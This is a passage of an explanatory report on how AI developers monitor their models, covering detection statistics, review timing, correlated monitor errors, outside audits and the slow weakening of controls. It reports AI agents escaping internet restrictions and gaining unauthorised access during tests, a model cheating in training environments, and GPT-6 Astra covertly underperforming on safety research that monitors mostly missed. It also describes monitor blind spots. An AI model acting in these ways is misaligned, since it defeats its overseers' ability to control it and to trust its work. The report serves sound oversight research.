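Zhou and colleagues also used records from an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones. But many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said the update had improved their notes, which were better organised and had less unnecessary information. The alarm correctly indicated that the notes had changed, but rolling back the update in response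 would have been a mistake.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) avoids that confusion by testing whether a service's rate of misses stays within an agreed limit, even as its operators change the configuration. This is closer to what a safety team needs to know, but someone has to determine which answers were misses. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) offers a test for models that continue to adapt after release. It uses the model's uncertainty in place of correct answers, so its conclusions depend on whether that uncertainty tracks real errors.

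Conversations also violate the assumption of independence. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier answers, and tools feed results back into later requests. The method in *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026) tolerates only certain forms of dependence over time. The methods may also take a while to reach ordinary practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues for anytime-valid tests in monitoring automated risk decisions but uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.

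### The latency budget

An alarm is in time only if there is still time to act on it. Latency is the delay between an event and a response, and engineers can set a budget for it:

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm becomes unacceptable

The shop's managers earlier accepted at most 30 unauthorised purchases beyond the usual number. At the shop's new size, the faulty version adds 90 a day, so the shop has eight hours after the release to suspend purchasing. The agent team needed a day to investigate and act when the shop was smaller, so it would now miss that deadline even if the alert arrived instantly.

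Daily counts are too slow as well. If the shop counts hourly, it has to raise the CUSUM threshold to ln 24,000, about 10.1, to keep the same 1,000 days between false alarms. A test tuned to the tenfold rise, using the 71% of cases that survive both filters, would take about two and a half hours. One way to divide the eight hours is:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags a session and a reviewer confirms the case | 1 hour |
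| Enough confirmed cases accumulate for an alarm | 2.5 hours |
| The engineer on call decides | 3 hours |
| The suspension takes effect in every app | 30 minutes |
| Reserve | 1 hour |

To decide in three hours, the engineer would probably have to suspend purchasing before looking for the cause. A rise from 10 to 12 bad purchases a day leaves 15 days before the limit, which is ample time to decide, but the CUSUM takes 37 days to detect the rise. The managers would have to accept more harm from small changes or find those changes by testing before release.

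Detection may account for little of the time it takes to stop a problem. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service that should have been unavailable to it. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began work three minutes later. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, so instant detection would have shortened the nearly three-hour delay by only about 15 minutes.

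In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a flag was false. If that rule covered this run, somebody should have stopped it two hours earlier. The rule is sensible because it gives the decision a deadline and makes stopping the default. In November the company also limited the action time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service that must authorise every request for model output in OpenAI's research systems. After the service is told to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds, and if the service itself fails, it denies all requests. This shortens only the last part of the budget, so the confused decision in the September incident would still have taken most of the time.

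### Before the action, just after it, or periodically

Some harms leave no time to respond. An agent can delete a database in a second, so only a monitor that checks the command before it runs can prevent this. Other harms build up over weeks, and no check of a single action would reveal them.

| Timing of review | Main cost | Harms it can stop | Harms it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Every checked action waits, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work | Single, irreversible acts, such as a deletion or a leak | Harm from many actions that each look acceptable |
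| Just after the action or session | Computing and reviewers' time, with no waiting for users | Repetition, spread, and damage that someone can still undo | Harm that is complete within minutes |
| Periodic | Staff time for samples and studies | Slow trends, and patterns across many users | Anything that happens between two reviews |

Developers limit the disruption from blocking by checking only actions that could do serious damage. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in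 four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewing agent rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. Blocking also cannot replace later review, because nobody checked the 9,280 other actions in their figures beforehand, and some of them could still cause harm.

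How much work a false alarm creates depends heavily on who resolves it. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. If every block ended the session, the feature would be impractical for long tasks. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, so that it can try something safer, and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The shop could similarly ask users to confirm flagged purchases before payment. Its 1,000 daily false alarms would then require one extra click from each of 1,000 users, whereas checking them afterwards would take the shop's staff most of 90 hours.

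Asking a person to approve every action, the traditional form of blocking, appears to work badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the gap is so wide that these factors are unlikely to explain all of it.

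Review after the event avoids making the agent wait, but the result may arrive after other controls have already approved the agent's work. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their internal agents after a session ends, with a delay of about 30 minutes in the structure they analysed. By then, an engineer may already have approved the agent's code and merged it into the company's software. If merging had to wait for the monitor's result, the same review could catch a problem before the code was merged, and for security-related code the half-hour delay would usually be acceptable.

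Computing requirements also limit monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its most capable models in training and evaluation took roughly 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. A company can more easily provide that much computing for its riskiest work than for every conversation with the public.

### Monitors that share blind spots

A company with an unreliable monitor may add a second one. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad purchases, and an alarm from either is enough. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that both will miss only 4%. The correct calculation is:

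chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A has missed

The second factor is 20% only if the monitors fail independently. If B misses half of the cases that A misses, because both misread the same ambiguous remarks, together they miss 10%. If B misses every case that A misses, together they miss 20%, the same as A alone.

Language models often make errors on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave the same items to nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A panel of k judges with average error correlation φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ) independent judges, or about 2.2 for this panel. All nine were wrong on 51 items (about 5%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated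 between models from the same developer, and also between the more accurate models. Using two of the best models therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

In a two-stage filter, where both monitors must flag a case, shared errors do little harm to recall because the second stage tends to recognise what the first one did. However, it also tends to repeat the first stage's false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates that adding a second, independent judge could raise the share of real findings among alarms from 14% to 57% in one example, but warns that much of this gain disappears if both stages use models from the same family. It describes two prompts to one model as a single detector with extra delay. Anthropic's measurements show that this is not always true. Both stages of its classifier received the same prompt except for the final instruction, and the second still removed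 95% of the first one's false alarms, presumably because it was allowed to reason.

The safe way to measure how well monitors work together is to run them all on the same known cases and count the cases they all miss, as Anthropic did. Its experiment with paid testers allows this count for a person and a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all 1,053. Adding the human check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

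The formula for a first detection assumes that every bad purchase has the same 80% chance of discovery, so a shared blind spot can also make it misleading. Suppose four in five unauthorised purchases are made in English and the rest in Spanish, and the monitor catches all of the English ones and none of the Spanish ones. Its recall is still 80%, and the shop will find its first case within an hour. But the shop could then run the monitor on every session for a year without finding a Spanish case. A second monitor would help only if it worked in Spanish. The shop should test recall separately for each language before relying on the average.

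## How do AI developers monitor their models today, and how well does it work?

AI developers run two largely separate monitoring operations. They monitor public use of their models mainly to catch people who misuse them, and internal use mainly to catch models that misbehave. A company can ban a customer's account, but it has to respect that customer's privacy. Inside the company, it can record everything an agent does, and it has more reason to, because the agent may be working on the code that trains or monitors the next model.

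### Public use

Some monitoring happens during the conversation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes classifiers that read what users send to its released models and what the models reply, and that block prohibited activity such as writing malware. For biological weapons, the company wants to miss almost nothing, so it accepts false alarms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this in a public reply to a critic, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that months of work on the classifiers had not removed the problem, that biologists joke about how much the classifiers block, and that competitors sometimes advertise looser ones. Because people who want to build a weapon are so rare, most of the users that even a good classifier stops will be harmless.

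Investigators look for misuse that classifiers don't block by searching for patterns across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's investigators, for example, used Clio to find a group of accounts working together. Investigators usually respond to misuse by banning accounts. Anthropic reports that in mid-September 2025 its staff noticed suspicious activity, which they later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days, staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. The attackers had already broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring limited the harm but did not prevent it.

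Developers then publish some of these cases in threat reports. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. For each attacker, the company tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the attack. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reports on hackers who use the company's Gemini models. In November 2025 it described disabling the accounts and other assets of several such groups, and Google used what it learned to improve its classifiers and the model.

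Threat reports help other companies recognise the same attackers, though a case from December may reach them nine months later. The reports are poor evidence of how well monitoring works, because they contain only the abuse that a developer found and chose to publish. If a company reported ten cases one year and twenty the next, readers could not tell whether abuse had grown or detection had improved.

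Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the company's models. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. After noticing it, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low".

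The missing safeguard could go unnoticed for as long as eleven months because a classifier that is switched off raises no alarms, much like one that has nothing to flag. The invented shop could tell the two apart because its staff made test purchases every month in every app. An AI company could likewise send harmless test messages that the classifier should block, using every route by which people reach its models, including those that only contractors use.

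### From monitor to reviewer inside the company

Internal monitoring mostly happens after an agent has finished its work, which developers call offline or asynchronous monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models read transcripts of what the agents did and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. At the generic developer that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, filters discard some of the flags and a model summarises the rest before human review, and people examine only a minority of cases in depth.

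A real problem has to survive every step before a person can act on it:

chance that a person recognises it = coverage × monitor's recall × share that passes the filter × share that people read × chance that the reader judges it correctly

With invented values of 99.9%, 80%, 90%, 30% and 90%, the result is about 19%. Raising coverage from 99.9% to 100% would barely change that result, while reading 60% of cases instead of 30% would double it. A company's coverage figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole channel works.

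OpenAI published unusually specific figures on its monitoring in early 2026. Its monitor, then a version of GPT-5.4, read about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It had access to everything the coding agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. The more severe cases went to people for review within about 30 minutes. OpenAI also ran other monitors over each session, including older models, partly in case a model was lenient with copies of itself.

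Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues its own hidden plan.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to examine properly. If the total was 20 million sessions, the unmonitored 0.1% of traffic would be up to 20,000 sessions. These came mainly from custom or local set-ups, where other safeguards may also be missing.

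Anthropic described a similar system around the same time, in its February 2026 risk report. The report listed automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, along with checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and whatever employees noticed in ordinary use. People read roughly 30 of the system's summaries a week. OpenAI had about 46 moderate alerts a week, so reviewers at the two companies seem to have had a similar number of cases to consider, although an alert and a summary are not the same thing.

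Whether reading 30 summaries a week is enough depends on how many the system produces and how staff choose which to read. If it produced 300 a week and staff read a random 30, they would take ten weeks, on average, to read about a fault that appeared in one summary each week. If the system ranked the summaries accurately by severity and staff read from the top, they would see a severe fault almost at once but might never see a mild, persistent one.

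### What changed in the second half of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside partner running the tests had mistakenly left internet access open, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards included in released versions.

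Anthropic put a great deal of work into monitoring its internal coding agents that year, but admitted in August that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling is especially risky for such evaluations because they may run thousands of times and reward a model for persistence in getting around obstacles.

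The company then built a classifier that detects when an agent is trying to escape its testing environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It blocks the agent's action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A modified version now runs in high-risk training environments, where Anthropic had to take care that training would not reward a model for evading the monitor. Offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents based on the company's most advanced models. Two weeks earlier, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* had said that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all work on sensitive computing clusters. The August announcement does not give a new figure for how many summaries people read.

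Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor them continuously. The monitor should check the model's actions against what the exercise permits, and stop the run and alert a person if the model goes beyond that. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that by November the company had temporarily stopped many of its evaluations that give models internet access, and had added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need internet access.

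OpenAI extended its monitoring over the same months to the training and evaluation of its most capable models:

| | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI's monitors read | About 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Also the training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| OpenAI's time to human review | About 30 minutes for more severe flags | About 18 minutes in the incident of 20 September |
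| What Anthropic's monitors read | Claude Code sessions, and samples of many evaluations | Most internal use of its most advanced agents |
| Where Anthropic can block an action in real time | Some high-risk evaluations and the most autonomous internal agents | Also its own cybersecurity evaluations and high-risk training environments |

The 18 minutes come from the single incident described earlier, so they may not be typical.

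### Searching the records for what monitoring missed

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from other tests with internet access. Staff discovered these in August while collecting transcripts for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. They included a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

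Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that remained. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring about the number of similar incidents, since a search this wide is unlikely to have missed another whole set of transcripts. It is weaker evidence about the search's recall. A method that found only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and the four were similar because the same partner had built all the tests. Anthropic could have learned more by planting varied artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

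Anthropic has also reported problems with human review of the practice tasks, or environments, that it uses to train models. Automated monitors check these environments for flaws that would let a model score well by cheating. In February, this kind of monitoring showed signs of cheating in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and staff went back to a version of the model from three days earlier. By spring, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and flaws piled up faster than staff could fix or remove them. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them during that time.

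Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Thomas would put this in class 1, where a controller receives adequate feedback but does not act on it. More flags would not have helped, and might have made reviewers quicker to dismiss them. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. It suspects that the remaining flaws in its environments contributed to the summer's incidents, but has not established this.

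### How much do the monitors miss?

OpenAI's best evidence for its monitor in early 2026 came from comparing the monitor's flags with employees' reports. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every session that employees separately reported as worrying, as well as others they had not reported. This is a sensible check because the employees did not depend on the monitor, but it tests only the kind of problem that a busy engineer notices. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, a monitor that caught only 86% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

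METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies safeguards against untrustworthy AI, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to review its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, as CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use and that the findings had helped it strengthen the system as it expanded. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

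Two people found these problems in three weeks, in a system that had run for months and whose published results looked excellent. A monitor can therefore have a very good record on the sessions it reads and still have gaps that its operators don't know about. The findings do not show that any agent had used these weaknesses.

The most direct evidence that monitoring misses some behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, the company reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as research into making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. Employees had noticed the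 problem in their own work, but the company's monitors mostly missed it.

Even on the tasks it did better, the model would fail to complete 84% of the items, so a single failure would be little reason for suspicion. The gap would appear only in a comparison of many results. Using a standard significance test and assuming independent items, a developer would need nearly 500 items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. This calls for regular comparisons of matched tasks, alongside the monitors that read sessions one at a time.

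OpenAI found that the poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. It said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors. That makes the motive less alarming, but the people relying on the research still didn't know that the model could have done better. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training when a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

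By April, Anthropic had not evaluated its follow-up investigations of the cases its monitors flag. Even a monitor that flagged every serious case would be of limited use if investigators then mistook those cases for innocent errors.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low overall risk rating therefore depends more on the belief that the models are not badly misaligned, or not capable enough to do great harm in secret, than on confidence that monitoring would catch them.

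METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The version they read contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

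Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. This makes the criticism more credible. The criticism also implies that someone who had carefully read everything Anthropic published would have overestimated the monitoring.

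Anthropic also warned in the August report that models may understand its oversight better than its researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, a monitor's test results may overstate how well it would work in real use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

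### Letting outsiders test the claims

A developer that evaluates its own monitoring chooses the tests, sees all the results and decides what to publish. Several projects in 2026 gave outsiders part of that work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from agents they use internally. A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitoring of agents from inside the company, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

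In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The plan, as Zvi Mowshowitz sets it out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developers' intentions:

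1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The fourth is a claim about monitoring, and the third depends on it. If models made three attempts in a year, monitors with a recall of 80% would miss all three less than 1% of the time, while monitors with a recall of 10% would miss all three 73% of the time. A year without reports would therefore be good evidence that there had been no attempts if recall were 80%, but very weak evidence if it were 10%. The same caution applies to OpenAI's five months without an alert at the highest level, until someone has measured how often the monitors would catch such a case.

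For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, the monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems flagged. Apollo will also have the computing power to run its own experiments. It can therefore examine more than METR could with a written report, including cases that the monitors did not flag.

OpenAI keeps considerable control over Apollo's access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and fixed periods. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI must authorise them. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

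Apollo will publish two reports, and the second will cover internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, so readers may not see all the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. To use an employee's statement that it cannot verify independently, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI, and it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

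Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Following a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman said that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. The narrower terms work for testing a claim that both sides have already written down. They would be less likely to expose a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor conversations, because an assessor restricted to agreed claims and models may have no reason to ask whether a classifier is running elsewhere.

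## Why does monitoring become less reliable over time?

Apollo's reports will describe OpenAI's monitoring as it was during a four-month visit. A monitoring channel that passes such an inspection can later become less reliable even if every part still works. Permissions, workloads and habits change gradually, the company replaces its models, and the people who read the alerts get used to seeing alerts.

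STPA is less suited to finding this kind of decline because analysts use it to look for particular unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. The analyst divides the work into tasks and records what starts each one, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what rules govern it and how much time it has. Two tasks are linked if the product of one affects any of these things for the other. The analyst then asks what could happen if several linked tasks varied at once, each within acceptable limits.

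Carlucci and colleagues modelled six tasks around an internal coding agent. Engineers specify the work, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors read the finished sessions. The other two tasks are providing the computing infrastructure and setting the policies. The researchers used the links between the six tasks to derive four patterns by which good controls could weaken.

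They inferred these patterns from public documents and have not observed them at any company, which is a serious limitation because Hollnagel designed FRAM for studying how people actually work. A language model helped suggest candidate patterns. The researchers dropped two candidates, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that works against its controls.

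### Controls that loosen together

Policies determine what the agent may access, how much review its code needs and when a monitor raises an alert. Over several months, a safety team might grant exceptions to the access rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent writes more and more code. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster with fewer interruptions, so they all weaken control.

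For example, if four independent safeguards each miss 10% of faulty changes, one faulty change in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate rises to 20%, 16 in 10,000 do. The miss rate for the whole system has risen sixteenfold, while each team has seen its own rate double.

Deleting a rule because it has caught nothing is especially risky. If the rule covers an event that happens once every two years on average, it has about a 60% chance of catching nothing in a given year, even if it works perfectly. Before deleting it, the team should plant an artificial case and see whether the rule flags it.

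The simplest remedy for exceptions is to give each one an expiry date. A company that grants ten a month with no expiry date has 120 after a year. If each lapses after 90 days unless someone renews it, only about 30 remain in force, plus any that staff renew. But work stops when a permission that somebody still needs lapses, and busy managers may start to renew everything automatically. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the number and age of exceptions, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Auditors could then see whether managers were renewing exceptions without considering them.

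### A new model under old monitors

The second pattern is a sudden mismatch between an upgraded model and monitors still tuned to its predecessor. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how much a monitor's results can differ between models. In one experiment, a monitor based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for cheating by several models on programming tasks, without seeing their written reasoning. At a fixed threshold, it caught 86% of one model's cheating but 61% of the cheating by versions trained to have a particular character.

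Most of the gap came from differences in which tasks each model cheated on. For example, a hypothetical monitor might catch 90% of faults in short tasks and 50% in long ones. If nine in ten of the old model's faults occur in short tasks, the monitor's overall recall is 86%. If only three in ten of the new model's faults do, overall recall falls to 62%, even though recall on each kind of task is unchanged.

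It is hard to interpret a change in the number of alerts after an upgrade. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many of the more severe flags as its predecessor. OpenAI also found that the new model's written reasoning was a less dependable signal for monitors. The model may well have behaved better, but we can't conclude that from the lower count alone.

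The remedy is to recalibrate the monitors on known cases whenever the model changes. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar with a monitor for cheating in its evaluations. Staff adjusted it several times to reduce false alarms, tested it on cheating identified by hand, and treated the resulting counts as a lower bound.

Known cases are hard to collect. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a company needs roughly 250 for each kind of task it wants to check separately. The best cases come from the new model, which hardly anyone has used yet. The company could delay the release until it has enough cases, or release the model with fewer permissions and extend them as evidence accumulates. It could also accept a margin of error of ten points, which would require only about 60 cases for each kind of task.

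### Agent-written work as the standard for agents

Once the company accepts an agent's code, later agents read it as context. Agents also write tests and documentation, and reviewers learn from the existing code what normal code looks like. If the agents tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the tests they write probably won't catch it either. Carlucci and colleagues warn that over months the agents' biases could become part of the standards used to detect them.

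If agent-written tests replaced 5% of the remaining human-written ones every month, they would make up 46% of the total after a year. The share of changes that pass might stay the same or rise, so engineers would get no warning from the usual figures. The same can happen to a monitor if engineers train each version on the previous version's verdicts.

One protection is a separate set of tests that people write from the original requirements and that agents cannot edit. Skilled people have to spend time keeping these tests up to date, and the use of agents may have made those skills rarer. Another protection is to send staff some raw sessions that no AI has selected or summarised. A team that reads 50 random sessions a week has an 87% chance of seeing, within four weeks, at least one example of something that happens in 1% of sessions. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 17 hours a week.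 For something that happens in one session in 10,000, the chance is only 2%, so raw samples are useful almost only for exposing common blind spots. They also show staff more of their colleagues' work, which those colleagues may not welcome.

### Reviewers who read the explanation first

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and may not ask what else the code does. The agent's view of its own work therefore influences the review. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this affects careful reviewers too, so haste is not the cause.

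They do not measure how strong this effect is. A company could measure it by planting faults and showing the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers. If reviewers caught 80% of the faults without the explanation and 70% with it, the company would need about 290 planted faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a large developer but not for most deployers.

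Reviewers could instead read the task and the code first, write a sentence on what the code does, and only then open the explanation. This takes longer, and it can be a handicap with difficult code, where a good explanation keeps a reviewer from misunderstanding. The method makes most sense for security-related changes. Spending four extra minutes on each of 300 such changes a week would add 20 hours of weekly review time.

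### Alarm fatigue

Monitoring can also become less reliable because people who hear too many alarms, most of them unimportant, begin to respond late or not at all. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and hospitals have studied it for years. According to figures collected in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or about one every 105 seconds, and more than 80% need no action.

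Nurses who consider more of their alarms pointless report more alarm fatigue (AF). *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) reports an average fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses who judged less than 30% of alarms pointless, and 35.4 among those who judged more than 70% pointless. Years of experience made no significant difference. The survey can't establish the cause, since tired nurses may also judge more alarms to be pointless.

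Measurements of behaviour are stronger evidence. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Only 38.9% of responses met this standard at first. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, 46.9% did, so more than half were still ineffective. The figures don't show how many patients were at risk, because silencing a false alarm without checking it also counted as ineffective.

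These rates will not apply directly to people who read alerts from a queue rather than at a bedside, but the reason for the behaviour probably does. At the invented shop, where about 7% of unfiltered alarms were real, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 93% of the time. People can also get used to alarms without seeing many of them, as they did at Moerdijk after a few earlier restarts.

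AI companies can observe the problem more easily than hospitals can. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, had to film nurses to study their responses, whereas a company's review software can record when each alert arrives, when someone opens it and how long they spend on it. Planted alerts would also show whether reviewers reach the right conclusion. If a team handles 40 alerts a day and sees a real problem about once a month, planting two cases each working day would give it about 40 more to recognise each month, which would take about seven hours at ten minutes each. The company should tell reviewers that a case was planted only after they finish handling it, or they may treat a real incident as a drill.

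Hospitals also try to reduce the number of alarms, partly by adjusting alarm settings to the patient, and the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) reports that such programmes have been effective. But an AI company that simply deleted its noisiest rules would be loosening its controls in the way Carlucci and colleagues describe. It could instead move low-value flags from the urgent queue to a weekly sample, though staff would then discover some problems days later.

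### Overcorrection after an incident

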